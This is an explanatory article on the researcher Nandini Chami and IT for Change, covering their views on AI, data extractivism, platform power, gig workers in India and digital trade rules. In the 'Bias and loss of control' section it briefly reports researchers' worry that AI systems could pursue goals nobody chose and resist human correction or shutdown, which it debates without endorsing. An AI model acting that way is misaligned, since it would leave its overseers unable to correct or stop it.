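# Nandini Chami on AI, the digital economy and the right to development in the Global South

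## Who is Nandini Chami, and what does she think is at stake in AI?

Nandini Chami is a researcher and policy advocate who works on how digital technology affects the Global South, the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific, which have less economic and technological power. She is deputy director of IT for Change, a not-for-profit organisation in Bengaluru, India. She and Anita Gurumurthy, its executive director and her usual co-author, argue that AI and the data economy widen the gap between rich and poor countries, and that poorer countries need control over data, freedom to pursue industrial policy and a recognised right to development.

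According to the Platform Cooperativism Consortium's short profile, *Nandini Chami*, her job combines advocacy at the UN on data, gender and development with support for a field centre, Prakriye, which trains women's organisations to use digital tools. That mix is typical of IT for Change, which turned 25 in July 2025. In its annual report for 2025-26, IT for Change describes training teachers from every district of Karnataka to use recorded stories in language lessons, as well as its submissions to a UN working group on data governance that includes Gurumurthy. The organisation is small, with an income of about 101 million rupees, roughly a million US dollars, in the year to March 2026.

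An organisation of that size reaches the UN through coalitions, mainly the Global Digital Justice Forum, a group of more than 45 civil society organisations for which IT for Change acts as secretariat. The forum puts much of its effort into the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), a UN process that began in Geneva in 2003 and sets aims for digital development. Chami spoke for IT for Change when the General Assembly reviewed twenty years of the process in December 2025. According to the summary in IT for Change's *WSIS+20 Overall Review*, she used her three minutes to ask for levies on technology companies to pay for digital infrastructure, for every country's right to tax digital services that cross its borders, and for an international "AI constitution". IT for Change (2026) announced her as speaker or moderator in five sessions at the WSIS Forum in Geneva in July 2026. The ITU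 (2026), the UN telecommunications agency, lists her as facilitator of the one on AI policy, which brings together ministers and senior officials.

She has little faith in the way such meetings work. Digital policy at the UN relies on the multistakeholder model, in which companies, governments, engineers and campaigners deliberate together. In a 2025 interview that she gave alone, Bot Populi's *Claiming the Zone of Productive Discomfort*, Chami agreed that campaigners belong in the room but objected to giving all parties an equal footing, as if profit and the public interest never conflicted. She also complained that nobody explains how the dialogue is supposed to lead to rules. The people who run the internet's address system developed the model, and she sees no reason why a method for managing addresses should settle questions of human rights or data flows. At the December meeting, a speaker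 for the Internet Society, a body that promotes an open internet, defended the model, crediting it with a network that has brought countries historic economic growth, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Afternoon session* (2025). Both may be right, since voluntary cooperation suits the joining of networks, where everyone gains from a common standard, but is a poor way to agree on a tax, which somebody has to pay.

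### Platforms, data and the AI stack

A platform is a company that runs a digital marketplace or network, sets its rules and collects data on everyone who uses it. A ride-hailing company, for example, sets the fare, picks the driver and records every trip. Those records are personal data when they point to an individual, as one passenger's weekly trips to a clinic do. Non-personal data, such as soil moisture readings across a district, cannot be traced to an individual. The distinction is not always clear, since in a village where everyone knows who owns which plot, a lender can learn something about the owner from a soil reading. Gurumurthy, Chami and their colleague Rudraksh Lakra covered both kinds of data in a 2024 policy brief on AgriStack, the Indian government's system of farm data, which IT for Change's *Nandini Chami* lists among her work.

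The AI stack is the set of layers needed to make and use AI, including chips, cloud computing, data, models and applications. For example, a farmer might photograph a diseased leaf and get the name of the blight from an app, which is the top layer. The app sends the picture to a model, which developers trained on thousands of labelled photographs and which runs on rented servers full of specialised chips. The farmer's country may have produced only the app. Ownership is much more concentrated in the lower layers. Wai Sit Si Thou of the UN's trade and development body told a panel in June 2025 that Nvidia makes 90% of the graphics processors AI depends on, according to Digital Watch's *Open Forum #64 Local AI Policy Pathways for Sustainable Digital Economies* (2025).

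"Global South" is the loosest of these terms. It clearly covers a shopkeeper in Nairobi who takes orders through an American company's messaging service, because she depends on a technology that her country neither owns nor regulates very effectively. China is harder to classify. It negotiates alongside developing countries at the UN, but the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance say in a joint statement that a handful of American and Chinese corporations dominate AI. CIPESA (2026), an African digital policy organisation, published the statement in July 2026. In practice, the distinction that matters to Chami is between those who own the stack and those who rent it.

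### The 2023 interview

Gurumurthy and Chami's fullest short statement of their views on AI is an interview from October 2023, eleven months after the release of ChatGPT. Sally Burch, a journalist who directs the Latin American agency ALAI, interviewed them together for the magazine *Internet Ciudadana*, and the answers are from both of them.

Gurumurthy and Chami began by objecting to the term "artificial intelligence", which they said leaves out the social origins of what the technology produces and "mystifies the machine". They prefer "digital intelligence", which covers the whole system of people and software that solves a problem and places AI in the same line of development as computing, the internet and big data. Their term also implies that if social knowledge and human work are the raw material, the people who supplied them have some standing to ask for a share of the product. But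 a name is not enough to support that inference. Cotton growers supply the raw material for shirts but do not own the shirts, because they sell the cotton. Gurumurthy and Chami have to show that the suppliers of data had no comparable chance to set a price or refuse the sale. The name has not caught on, and IT for Change now uses "AI" in its own titles.

Both of them see potential benefits in AI. They compared its rise to the arrival of the printing press, and said it could enhance human creativity and redistribute work in a way that would achieve the Keynesian dream of a better life for all. (The economist John Maynard Keynes predicted in 1930 that rising productivity would shrink the working week to fifteen hours.) But they complained that the pursuit of financial returns now steers AI development away from these goals.

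They listed environmental harm first among the threats and called it the greatest. Their figures have not held up well as evidence. They likened the carbon footprint of BLOOM, an open language model, to 60 flights between London and Paris, without saying whether they meant one passenger's share or the whole aircraft, and those readings differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Gurumurthy made a better argument at the June 2025 panel, as Digital Watch reports. She said that efficiency gains in chips bring little relief because developers use them to build bigger models. She added that between 2022 and 2025 yearly investment in AI had doubled from $100 billion to $200 billion, about three times what the world spends on adapting to climate change. That comparison is about spending priorities and does not measure emissions.

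The next issue was labour. Language models and content filters depend on workers who read and label hateful and violent material, and the interview cites the controversy over Sama, an outsourcing firm in Kenya, where such work caused psychological trauma. In her UN speech, Chami described a different case, a worker in India who folds hand towels hundreds of times a day with a camera on their head to produce training data for an AI that will never solve a problem in the worker's own life. Better pay, counselling and shorter shifts would partly address the injury to the Kenyan workers, but they would not resolve the Indian case, which is about who gets to use what the worker helped to make.

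The third threat is further off. Studies by the OECD and the International Labour Organization had found that generative AI, which produces text and images, put jobs in rich countries at greater immediate risk than jobs in poor ones. This did not reassure Gurumurthy and Chami. They expected rich countries to lose jobs first and gain productivity later, while countries that missed the change would stay in low-value work, like the indigo farmers who grew dye for British industry under colonial rule. The studies they cite support only the claim about rich countries. The claim about the countries left behind is a forecast that depends on their account of why a platform's early lead lasts. By February 2026, when the journalist Saumya Kalia (2026) interviewed them for *We Need To Remove The Halo Around AI*, they were warning that AI assistants already threaten the gains India made from software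 and office services. The South's better-paid workers may therefore not have the extra time that the pair expected in 2023.

Last, they feared the capture of public knowledge. Companies can train generative models on material that the public created or paid for, and no licence obliges them to give anything back. In their hypothetical example, a government opens its health records, a drug company uses them to build a private model of epidemics, and the government then has to rent the predictions in a health crisis. They pointed to patent monopolies on Covid medicines as a reason to take this risk seriously. They saw the same problem in art and language, citing Warli paintings by forest communities in India, on sale at Sotheby's with no acknowledgement of their origin, and Māori efforts to control the use of their language in training models. For authors, they favoured a collective licence,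 under which one organisation negotiates fees with AI companies and shares out the money. For cultural heritage, they suggested a trustee who could block abusive reuse.

Gurumurthy and Chami instead wanted a shift to "foundational rather than generative AI". The wording can be confusing, because engineers use "foundation model" for the large general-purpose systems that the two want to give less priority. They meant local diagnostic and predictive models for people who live from farming, livestock and forests. Such a model might use a district's rainfall, soil readings and pest reports to estimate the chance of an outbreak in the next two weeks and trigger a warning. It would have only this task, and a farmer could check its prediction against the field. Thou's advice to the June 2025 panel suggests how to do this in practice: use whatever infrastructure exists locally, let communities lead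 the data collection, keep the interface simple and make the tool work offline.

It is less clear whether this amounts to an alternative. A good local weather forecast draws on worldwide observations and usually on somebody else's global model. Gurumurthy herself asked the panel whether smaller autonomous systems "are even possible" alongside the general models that dominate the market. The case for local models is strongest where the scarce data is local, as with a crop disease that no global dataset covers.

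### Bias and loss of control

Most public argument about fairness in AI concerns bias, such as a hiring system that rejects women more often than equally qualified men. The system's makers can measure that gap, correct the data and test again. For Gurumurthy and Chami, much of the wrong may remain even if the correction works, because the people who labelled the data may have earned very little, the data may have come from communities that never agreed to supply it, and the profit may all go abroad. These are the wrongs they care about most, and an audit of the system's outputs cannot detect them. They told Kalia that attention should move from bias in the product to "the mode of production itself". They still worry about bias, and said in the same interview that language models encode discrimination by caste and gender. They also said that a single certificate of safety is no substitute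 for watching a system after its release, because many harms appear only in use.

Other researchers worry that AI systems will come to pursue goals nobody chose, and that people will be unable to correct or stop them. Gurumurthy and Chami are dismissive of this worry. They urged campaigners to reject "long-termism", which they explained as the belief that AI's existential risks to humanity will inevitably become real. Few people who worry about losing control of AI would accept that description. In philosophy, longtermism is the view that the interests of future generations should weigh heavily in what we do now, and the ordinary case for caution about advanced AI needs only a modest chance of disaster. Gurumurthy and Chami's remark works against fatalism and fits their attack on the "myth of ungovernability", the notion that AI is beyond the reach of law, but it does not address the argument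 that even a modest chance of disaster justifies caution.

They do take some dangerous capabilities seriously. As AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, spread through banking and welfare, malicious actors could use them to keep whole public services under attack, and the pair want red lines on where anyone may deploy them. At the June 2025 panel, Chami also argued for the precautionary principle over Silicon Valley's habit of moving fast and breaking things. Her reasons were that AI can do widespread harm to society and that private gain does not automatically bring public value. A precautionary rule would cover both a system that its makers can no longer control and one that wrecks a labour market, so people with quite different fears could support it.

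### The main texts

Chami rarely writes alone, and her ideas often cannot be separated from Gurumurthy's. Gurumurthy also speaks publicly about AI more often than Chami does. IT for Change's *Assessing the AI Moment from a Global South Perspective* records the organisation's AI work since 2016, and most of the talks it lists are Gurumurthy's. Chami's entry is a session on multilateral AI governance at the UN Science Summit in September 2024. Several later documents credit only an institution, including IT for Change's *AI Governance from the South* (2026), a brief on minimum conditions for AI, and the Global Digital Justice Forum's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), a submission to the UN. The German political foundation Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung lists an earlier article by Chami, on India's pandemic lockdown, on its author page *Nandini Chami*.

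| Date | Text | Who wrote or gave it | Chami's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Paper on AI governance as a "wicked problem" | Gurumurthy and Chami | Co-author |
| June 2020 | "Profiteering from the pandemic" | Listed by Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung under Chami | Contributor |
| October 2023 | Interview with Burch | Gurumurthy and Chami | Joint answers |
| 2024 | Policy brief on data sharing in AgriStack | Gurumurthy, Chami and Lakra | Co-author |
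| 2024 | Chapter in "Future of Global Governance" | Gurumurthy, Chami and Amay Korjan | Co-author |
| 2025 | Interview with Bot Populi | Chami | Sole interviewee |
| December 2025 | Speech to the UN General Assembly | IT for Change | Speaker |
| 2025-26 | Submission on AI, cultural rights and the right to development | IT for Change and the Global Digital Justice Forum | Institutional text |
| February 2026 | Interview with Kalia | Gurumurthy and Chami | Joint answers |
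| February 2026 | Brief on red lines and baselines for AI | IT for Change | Institutional text |
| May 2026 | Submission to the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Global Digital Justice Forum | Institutional text |

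## How, on her account, do data and AI widen the gap between rich and poor countries?

Gurumurthy and Chami (2020), in *The Intelligent Corporation*, trace the gap to how platforms grow. They wrote the essay for the Transnational Institute, a research organisation, more than two years before ChatGPT was released, and their examples are companies such as Amazon, Uber and Alibaba.

### How a platform becomes the market

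A platform starts by connecting people. A ride-hailing company links drivers to passengers, and each new user makes it more useful to the rest. Gurumurthy and Chami cite Metcalfe's law, the rule of thumb that a network's value comes from the number of its connections. Ten users can form 45 pairs, and a hundred can form 4,950. The company also records what its users do and uses the data to train its algorithms to better predict where passengers will be waiting and what they will pay. Better predictions shorten waits, which attracts more passengers and produces more data.

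Gurumurthy and Chami call the resulting lead an "intelligence premium", the lasting advantage a platform gains by learning more from data than its rivals can. They liken it to the premium that the first company to use an invention enjoyed in the industrial age. But rivals cannot copy the data from millions of past trips the way they could eventually copy a machine. To protect the premium, the platform treats its users' data as its own property, makes it hard for users to leave, and buys or outlasts its competitors. Outlasting them requires investors who will tolerate losses for a long time. The essay quotes the journalist Derek Thompson, who counted seven American consumer start-ups that would together lose nearly $14 billion in a year.

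Eventually the platform also sells its own goods in the marketplace it runs. They write that Amazon uses its sales data to find products in high demand and then launches own-brand versions that undercut the independent sellers. The competition lawyer Lina Khan calls this danger "appropriation" because the platform uses knowledge from the sellers' own trade to compete against them.

It is doubtful that the advantage companies gain from data is lasting. A routing algorithm improves very little from the ten-thousandth trip to the same airport, and users who keep several apps on their phones are hard to lock in. The evidence on profits is also unreliable. Gurumurthy and Chami report that Amazon's profits rose from 10% of sales in 2005 to 23% in 2015, but Amazon's accounts for 2015 show a net profit of less than 1% of sales. They must be using a much broader definition of profit, which they do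 not give.

### Data out, services in

Chami argues that the same process happens between countries. People in poorer countries produce the data, while the engineers, shareholders and servers are mostly in the United States or China. The companies then sell services built on the data back to the countries it came from. Those countries can use the services but get few of the skilled jobs and little of the profit, and end up, in the essay's words, "locked into the low-value parts of the new economic order". Gurumurthy and Chami call this data extractivism, comparing the taking of data from people and places that get little of the value made from it to the colonial extraction of raw materials.

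One of their African cases is Digifarm, a platform for small farmers that Safaricom, the telephone company behind the mobile money service M-PESA, was piloting in Kenya. Gurumurthy and Chami saw Digifarm as an attempt to take exclusive control of data on how farm households grow crops and handle credit, so that Safaricom could build financial services on it. A lender that knows a household's harvests and repayments can price a loan better than a cooperative without that data. If the household cannot take its record to another lender, it has trouble getting a competing offer.

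Digifarm is a good example of enclosure but a poor one of wealth leaving the country. Although Vodafone launched Safaricom, the company that runs Digifarm, the Kenyan state has long been a large shareholder, so part of the profit stays in Kenya. The essay also gives no figures for what the farmers borrowed, paid or earned.

Their South African case is better evidence of dependence. In 2012 the country's social security agency hired a payments company to distribute welfare. The company used its access to recipients' bank details to deduct money for loans and other services sold by its sister firms. According to Gurumurthy and Chami, the agency could do little to stop this, because the company threatened to leave with the entire database.

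### Farm data and the limits of consent

Much valuable data is non-personal. In *The Wicked Problem of AI Governance*, Gurumurthy and Chami (2019) argue that soil and weather readings, for example, can let a large supplier shape the markets for what farmers buy. Suppose a supplier has sensors on 700 of a district's 1,000 farms. It can see weeks ahead that the soil is short of potassium and too dry for the usual seed. It buys up the potash, raises the price where the shortage is worst, and discounts hardy seed only in villages where a rival dealer is active. The dealer has only last year's sales to plan from. After a few seasons he closes, and farmers buy from the supplier, whose app also tells them what they need.

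Asking the farmers for consent would not prevent this. Privacy law covers only personal data, and a moisture reading usually isn't personal. Even a farmer with a right to refuse has good reason to agree, since her readings are worth little and the advice is useful. The 300 who refuse gain nothing, because the supplier can estimate their soil from their neighbours' and they pay the same prices as everyone else.

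The harm depends on only one supplier having the readings. If five suppliers had them, they would compete to stock the right fertiliser, and the farmers would benefit. That is why Chami's later work on India's AgriStack covers rules for sharing farm data as well as safeguards.

### Detroit and Silicon Valley

The first three rows below give figures that Gurumurthy and Chami cite from *The Economist*, and the last two are calculated by dividing those figures.

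| | Detroit's top three carmakers, 1990 | Silicon Valley's top three companies, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $250 billion | $247 billion |
| Market value | $36 billion | Over $1 trillion |
| Employees | 1.2 million | 137,000 |
| Revenue per employee | About $208,000 | About $1.8 million |
| Market value per employee | $30,000 | Over $7.2 million |

Revenue per employee is almost nine times higher in the second column, and market value per employee is more than 240 times higher. American consumer prices rose by about 80% between the two dates, so revenue per employee is closer to five times higher in real terms. The Silicon Valley companies earned their revenue with far fewer staff, and investors expected much more of the future income to go to shareholders.

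Gurumurthy and Chami present this as capital's move towards "freedom from labour", but a company's payroll does not include everyone who makes its products. A company that designs phones in California and pays contractors in Asia to assemble them leaves the assemblers out of its headcount. The assemblers still do the work, but the contractors employ them, usually at lower wages. Because all six companies are American, the comparison also cannot show whether the gap between North and South has grown.

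### Who owns the platforms now?

The essay cites a 2019 report by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, which found that companies in the United States and China accounted for 90% of the market value of the world's 70 largest digital platforms, and those in Africa and Latin America for 1%. UNCTAD's 2021 report still put the US and Chinese share at 90%, according to Financial Nigeria.

UNCTAD's newest figures measure different things. The five largest digital multinationals raised their combined share of sales from 21% in 2017 to 48% in 2025, according to UNCTAD's *Highly concentrated digital markets put consumers at risk*, but this measures concentration among companies, whatever their nationality. In a ranking of the world's ten most valuable companies in UNCTAD's *Global trade endures policy changes and geoeconomic risks* (2025), eight are from the United States, one is from Saudi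 Arabia, one is from Taiwan and none is from mainland China.

The evidence from trade is more mixed. In 2025 developing countries increased their exports of services that can be delivered online, such as software and accounting, by 10%, and developed countries by 9%, according to UNCTAD's *Digital economy and technology* (2026). The South's share therefore rose slightly, to about a quarter. But because developed countries started from a much larger base, their exports grew by roughly $350 billion and those of developing countries by about $120 billion. Africa and Latin America together supplied only 2.5% of the world's exports of telecommunications and computer services. UNCTAD also found a widening gap within the developing world, between a few successful exporters and the rest, which a theory about North and South does not explain.

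The investment figures best support Gurumurthy and Chami's argument. UNCTAD's *Global investment rises 6% to $1.6 trillion, but development gains remain uneven* (2026) reports that low-income and lower-middle-income countries attracted more than 20% of investment in ordinary sectors between 2020 and 2025, but only about 10% in strategic ones. The strategic sectors include critical minerals and clean energy as well as AI infrastructure and chips, so the figure does not measure AI alone. There are also large exceptions. UNCTAD's *World Investment Report 2026* (2026) lists a data-centre project of about $41 billion by the Chinese company ByteDance in Brazil and one of $14.5 billion by Google's parent, Alphabet, in India. These are announcements, and locating a data centre in Brazil does not make it Brazilian-owned.

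### The essay's forecasts

Gurumurthy and Chami wrote that more than 40% of the world's workers would lose their jobs as AI disrupted manufacturing over the next 15 to 25 years, a period that runs to 2045. The forecast cannot be right as worded, because manufacturing employs far fewer than 40% of the world's workers. Inavate's *UN report says AI could affect 40% of jobs* covers a more recent estimate by UNCTAD, which is for jobs affected rather than jobs lost. AI affects a job if it changes some of the tasks, and the worker may keep the job or even do better in it.

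They also expected factories to return to rich countries as wages rose in poorer ones and AI replaced cheap labour. There is little sign of this so far. Manufacturing remains central to foreign investment in developing Asia, UNCTAD reports, and in 2025 American chip companies announced large plants in Singapore and Viet Nam. Even nearshoring, in which a company moves production closer to its customers without bringing it home, has been weak. The value of new projects announced in Mexico fell from about $44 billion to $24 billion in a year, partly because of uncertainty over trade policy, according to UNCTAD. This evidence is indirect, because none of these figures counts factories that moved back to rich countries. UNCTAD still warns, in its *Technology and Innovation Report 2025*, that AI can undermine the advantage of cheap labour.

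The essay's electricity forecast looks far too high. It forecasts that the devices of the data economy will use about a fifth of the world's electricity by 2030. The International Energy Agency now expects data centres to use 1,000 terawatt-hours that year, as Asianet Newsable reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026). That would be about 3% of world demand. The essay's figure seems to include networks and users' devices too, but those would have to use several times as much electricity as all the data centres for the forecast to be right.

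### Working under the algorithm in India

Chami has also studied how the intelligence premium affects people who work under it. *There's no ghost in the machine!* (Sanjay, Chami and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 26 workers and five union organisers in India, held between November 2024 and February 2025. IT for Change ran the study with the Centre for Labour Studies at the National Law School in Bengaluru. Chami was one of five people who conceived the study and one of four who carried it out and wrote it up.

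Thirteen of the workers came from one Amazon warehouse in Manesar, near Delhi. Of the others, seven delivered food, five provided services in people's homes and one drove for ride-hailing apps. The researchers found them through union organisers, through the apps and by asking interviewees to suggest others. Such a sample may well overrepresent unhappy workers, and it cannot show how common a problem is.

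The warehouse workers said they had to scan 1,200 items an hour while also loading trucks, for 14,000 to 18,000 rupees a month. Software recorded their idle time, and repeated warnings could get them blacklisted. One compared the job to riding a motorbike whose speedometer only the manager can see. At Urban Company, which sends cleaners and beauticians to people's homes, workers can let the app accept jobs for them. They may earn more, but they can no longer refuse jobs and find it hard to take a break. An organiser said that women with families therefore tend to avoid the feature and earn less.

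Food-delivery workers in Bengaluru believed that Zomato sent fewer orders to riders who were close to earning a bonus. They may be right, but a rider sees only his own phone, and a surplus of riders at dinner time could produce the same pattern. Only the company's records could settle the question. Sanjay and colleagues treat such accounts as authentic descriptions of the algorithm's logic, which interviews alone can't establish. The complaint about targets has broader support from a union survey they cite, in which four out of five of 1,838 Amazon warehouse workers in India called their targets difficult or very difficult.

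The study also found that workers for the Indian companies Zomato, Swiggy and Urban Company had complaints about opaque decisions similar to those of Amazon's workers. Even a driver for Namma Yatri, an Indian app that takes no commission, said it had offered him fewer rides after he cancelled some. Many of the workers used several platforms, but this had not freed them from this kind of management. A country in the South could own its platforms and still have the problem, which may be why the recommendations include cooperatives and a role for workers in designing the algorithms.

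### Is data really like a raw material?

Copying data doesn't take it away from anyone, unlike shipping copper out of a colony. A platform can copy a farmer's records while she keeps them, and a hundred others can use the same records. This weakens the comparison with colonial extraction, but not the complaint about exclusion. If sharing costs almost nothing, a company that keeps everyone else out is withholding something it could easily provide. The objection does change the remedy, because stopping data from leaving a country achieves little if the problem is that local firms and public bodies lack access to it.

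Another difficulty is that raw data may be worth little on its own. Turning soil readings into a forecast takes engineers and computing power, and both are scarce in poor countries. Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft control more than two thirds of the world's cloud market, UNCTAD reports, and the share of North American AI PhD graduates who went into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to 70% in 2020. A ministry that owned every soil reading in the country would be no richer if it had nobody to analyse them. Gurumurthy and Chami can reply that the analysts would have nothing to sell without the data, and that how the proceeds are divided depends on bargaining power. This reply is fair where the data is hard to replace, but weaker for data a company can do without, such as the clicks of another million users.

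The essay also barely mentions the benefits to users. A Kenyan who can send money home from her phone saves a journey, and a shopkeeper with a free messaging service can take orders without paying for a website. People may benefit from a service and still get a poor share of what it earns. But to show that a country has lost overall, Gurumurthy and Chami would need to subtract these gains from the profits that leave it, which they have not done.

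### Does cheap AI answer the complaint?

AI has become much cheaper since they wrote. The research group Epoch AI, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), estimated that the price of a given level of performance on AI tests falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a crop-diagnosis service that costs $1,000 to run today would cost $77 next year and about $6 the year after. Some strong models are also open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained model. An agricultural institute can run one on its own machines and adapt it to local crops, and the developer cannot switch it off.

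This seriously weakens the case for a lasting premium, at least for general-purpose models. If a competitor can match last year's best model at a small fraction of the price, the original developer cannot charge much for it. Countries that buy back AI services may then pay very little for them.

Many people who share Chami's concerns reply that access was never the main issue. Mhlanga's 2026 opinion article, *Beyond Access*, describes "participation without power", in which workers and small firms use digital systems that others control. In *Digital development enters the AI age* (2026), UNCTAD now similarly judges progress by whether countries can turn access into competitive firms and good jobs. Neither text measures how much control matters once access is cheap, and in other industries it often matters little. A country that imports all its tractors can farm well, provided several manufacturers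 compete to supply it.

Whether cheap access to AI is enough depends on how easily a user can change supplier. An institute that dislikes one language model can quickly download another, so cheap access resolves most of its complaint, although it still needs chips or a rented server. Cheaper AI does not make it easier for a Kenyan farmer to change lenders when one lender's database holds the farmer's only credit history.

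## What should developing countries do about data-flow rules and their own industries?

A government could order a foreign lender to keep its customers' records in the country, so that a regulator could inspect them or make the lender share them with rivals. Many trade agreements would forbid such an order. IT for Change has campaigned against these agreements for years, and Gurumurthy and Chami want developing countries to use the freedom they still have to build their own digital industries.

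### What the trade rules forbid

Burri (2025) points out in *Human Rights Implications of Digital Trade Law* that governments have written data-flow rules almost entirely in bilateral and regional deals. A common template is the USMCA, the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada that took effect in 2020.

The data-flow clause stops a government from restricting the transfer of data abroad for business. Suppose a health ministry lets a foreign company collect scans from public hospitals, but only if the scans stay in the country for a year while local researchers work on them. The company's government could challenge that condition. The clause has an exception for measures that serve a legitimate public purpose, so a privacy law has a reasonable chance of surviving a challenge. A rule meant to give local firms a head start is much less likely to survive, because the exception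 does not cover disguised restrictions on trade.

Another clause bans governments from requiring companies to store or process certain data inside the country as a condition of doing business there, a practice called data localisation. So a government could not guarantee customers for a new domestic cloud industry by making foreign companies use local data centres.

The source-code clause stops a government from demanding a company's code as a condition of allowing its product on the market. Regulators can still ask for the code in a specific investigation. A labour ministry could therefore examine a delivery app's software after riders complained, but would have trouble inspecting every app's code before licensing it.

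How much a data-flow clause limits a government depends on its exact wording. The RCEP, an Asia-Pacific agreement signed in 2020 whose members include China, also has clauses on data flows and localisation. But each member decides for itself whether a restriction is necessary, and the others cannot challenge that decision before the agreement's dispute panels. *The Digital Trade Data Heist* (2026), a paper from the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, rightly aims most of its criticism at agreements modelled on the USMCA.

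### IT for Change's case

IT for Change made its case in *The grand myth of cross-border data flows in trade deals*, written for a meeting of trade ministers at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in December 2017. The paper names no author, but UNCTAD's *Digital Economy Report 2021* credits it to Gurumurthy and others. It is unclear whether Chami was one of them.

The main argument against free data flows is that the data will go to the companies best able to use it, most of them American. A country that has signed away control of its data cannot later give its own firms first use of it. Supporters said free flows would help small firms sell abroad. IT for Change answered that 70% of small and medium-sized firms in Malaysia had no website and 90% of those in India had no internet access. Both figures must be far too high today, but firms still need internet access before they can sell abroad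 online.

The paper is more cautious about localisation than its title suggests. IT for Change called localisation non-negotiable as part of a wider strategy, but conceded that without public support for domestic firms and decent internet access it "may not amount to anything". Vietnam had extensive localisation rules but gained little from them. Chinese companies dominated its online market, local start-ups could not raise money, and the country was too small to shut out foreign platforms as China had done. UNCTAD's reviewers found the paper vague about what governments should do.

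IT for Change's *Cross-border ‘Data Flow With Data Rights’* (2022), a policy brief that also names no author, is more specific. At the 2019 G20 summit, Japan proposed the principle of "data free flow with trust", which added privacy and security to the older demand for free flows. India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to endorse it because their main complaint was about money. The brief instead proposes "data flow with data rights" and groups the rights into three generations. The first covers privacy and security, the second a person's right to the economic value of their data, and the third the collective rights of communities and nations to benefit from their data and be safe from group harms.

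IT for Change expects such rights to help data move across borders, arguing that money does so easily because everybody recognises who owns it. But money usually has one owner at a time, while the record of a taxi ride concerns the driver, the passenger, the company and the city. IT for Change would give the primary right to the person or community the data came from, and would give their country jurisdiction over the data wherever it is stored. This could work for a taxi ride in Nairobi, but it is much harder to apply to a language model trained on text from almost every country.

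IT for Change thinks governments may have to localise their most sensitive and valuable data until they agree on a global framework. It adds that hardly any country lets all its data leave freely, so the argument is about which data to restrict and how.

### From the WTO to bilateral deals

The WTO has not adopted the clauses that IT for Change feared. In October 2023 the United States, until then their main advocate, withdrew its support for them in the WTO's e-commerce talks, saying it wanted room for debate at home about how to regulate data and code. IT for Change had asked for the same room for developing countries. According to *Correcting the Record* (2024), a complaint from the American technology lobby CCIA, US negotiators had already abandoned data-transfer rules in their Indo-Pacific talks in the summer of 2023. The e-commerce text WTO negotiators settled on in July 2024 has no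 binding clause on free data flows, localisation or source code.

The text does bar its members from charging customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as a downloaded film. All WTO members had observed a moratorium on these duties since 1998, and it came up for renewal in Yaoundé in March 2026. Down To Earth's *WTO MC14* (2026) reports that the United States wanted a long or permanent extension, while Brazil would accept only about two years. The US trade office (USTR) blamed Brazil and Turkey for blocking an extension to the end of 2030 that 164 members had accepted, in its *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026). The moratorium expired on 30 March. The World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026) reports that 66 members with about 70% of world trade then agreed to apply the e-commerce text among themselves.

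WTO members are still arguing over whether the e-commerce agreement belongs in the WTO. In July the United States and Brazil joined India and Pakistan in questioning its status, while China and Singapore defended it, according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026). In October the United States criticised the WTO's head for accepting the deposit of the agreement, and the EU sided with her, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026).

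Developing countries now face more pressure in bilateral talks. In July 2025, as part of a tariff deal, Indonesia promised to provide certainty that companies could transfer personal data to the United States. Six years earlier, at the G20, it had joined India and South Africa in refusing to endorse even Japan's milder formula. A government that can refuse alongside others may give way when it negotiates alone with a large customer threatening tariffs. This is a good practical reason for IT for Change to want a global framework outside trade policy.

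### Digital industrialisation

A country gains little from the right to regulate data if it has no plan for using the data. Digital industrialisation is state policy to build domestic firms, infrastructure and skills that turn data into products and services. Chami's colleague Parminder Jeet Singh developed the concept in *Digital Industrialisation in Developing Countries* (2017), a paper for the Commonwealth Secretariat. He compares the platform that organises a whole sector to the factory of the industrial age.

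Singh would not have poor countries make everything themselves. A word processor designed for Germany works just as well in Ghana, and the world market already supplies such software cheaply. Data is local. A record of Accra's traffic is useful mainly in Accra, and whoever holds it has a large advantage in running the city's taxis. He therefore wanted governments to concentrate on data. His industrial policy has five parts:

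- laws that make electronic transactions easy and safe
- support for start-ups and other domestic digital firms
- public digital and data infrastructure
- regulation of platforms that are set to control whole sectors
- public or community platforms in a few key areas

Public data infrastructure matters most to Singh. A city could, for example, require every ride-hailing company to add its trip records to a shared database that all of them could use. They would then compete on price and service, and a newcomer would not have to spend years collecting data first. Such a database is one form of data commons, which is data held and governed as the shared resource of a community or society. He called his approach a mixed economy, with a public role larger than in the United States but more firmly bound by rules than in China.

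Gurumurthy and Chami take up the public side of this programme at the end of "The Intelligent Corporation". They adopt three demands from a manifesto released in November 2019 by the Just Net Coalition, a network of campaigners. The coalition wants economic rights over data, public ownership of critical platforms as utilities, and rules that leave room for cooperatives and local businesses. Start-ups, which Singh valued, hardly feature. Gurumurthy and Chami also relay some harsher ideas from social movements, such as making companies renew their charters every five years and capping founders' personal wealth.

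Gurumurthy and Chami identify a real gap in tax law, most of which assumes that a company has offices or factories where it does business. A platform can therefore earn a great deal in a country and pay little tax there. Their proposal on utilities is much less developed. They do not say which platforms are critical, what a government would pay for them, or how a small country could take over a service that runs from California.

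### Who should control India's farm data?

Chami's most detailed work on data sharing is about AgriStack, which India's agriculture ministry is building around three registries. These record who each farmer is, where the land lies and what crop is on it, as the ministry explains in ICRISAT's *Digital Public Infrastructure for Agriculture*. In 2021 a member of the upper house of parliament asked why the ministry had signed agreements with private companies before consulting the public. The minister replied that his department was still finalising the framework (Rajya Sabha, 2021).

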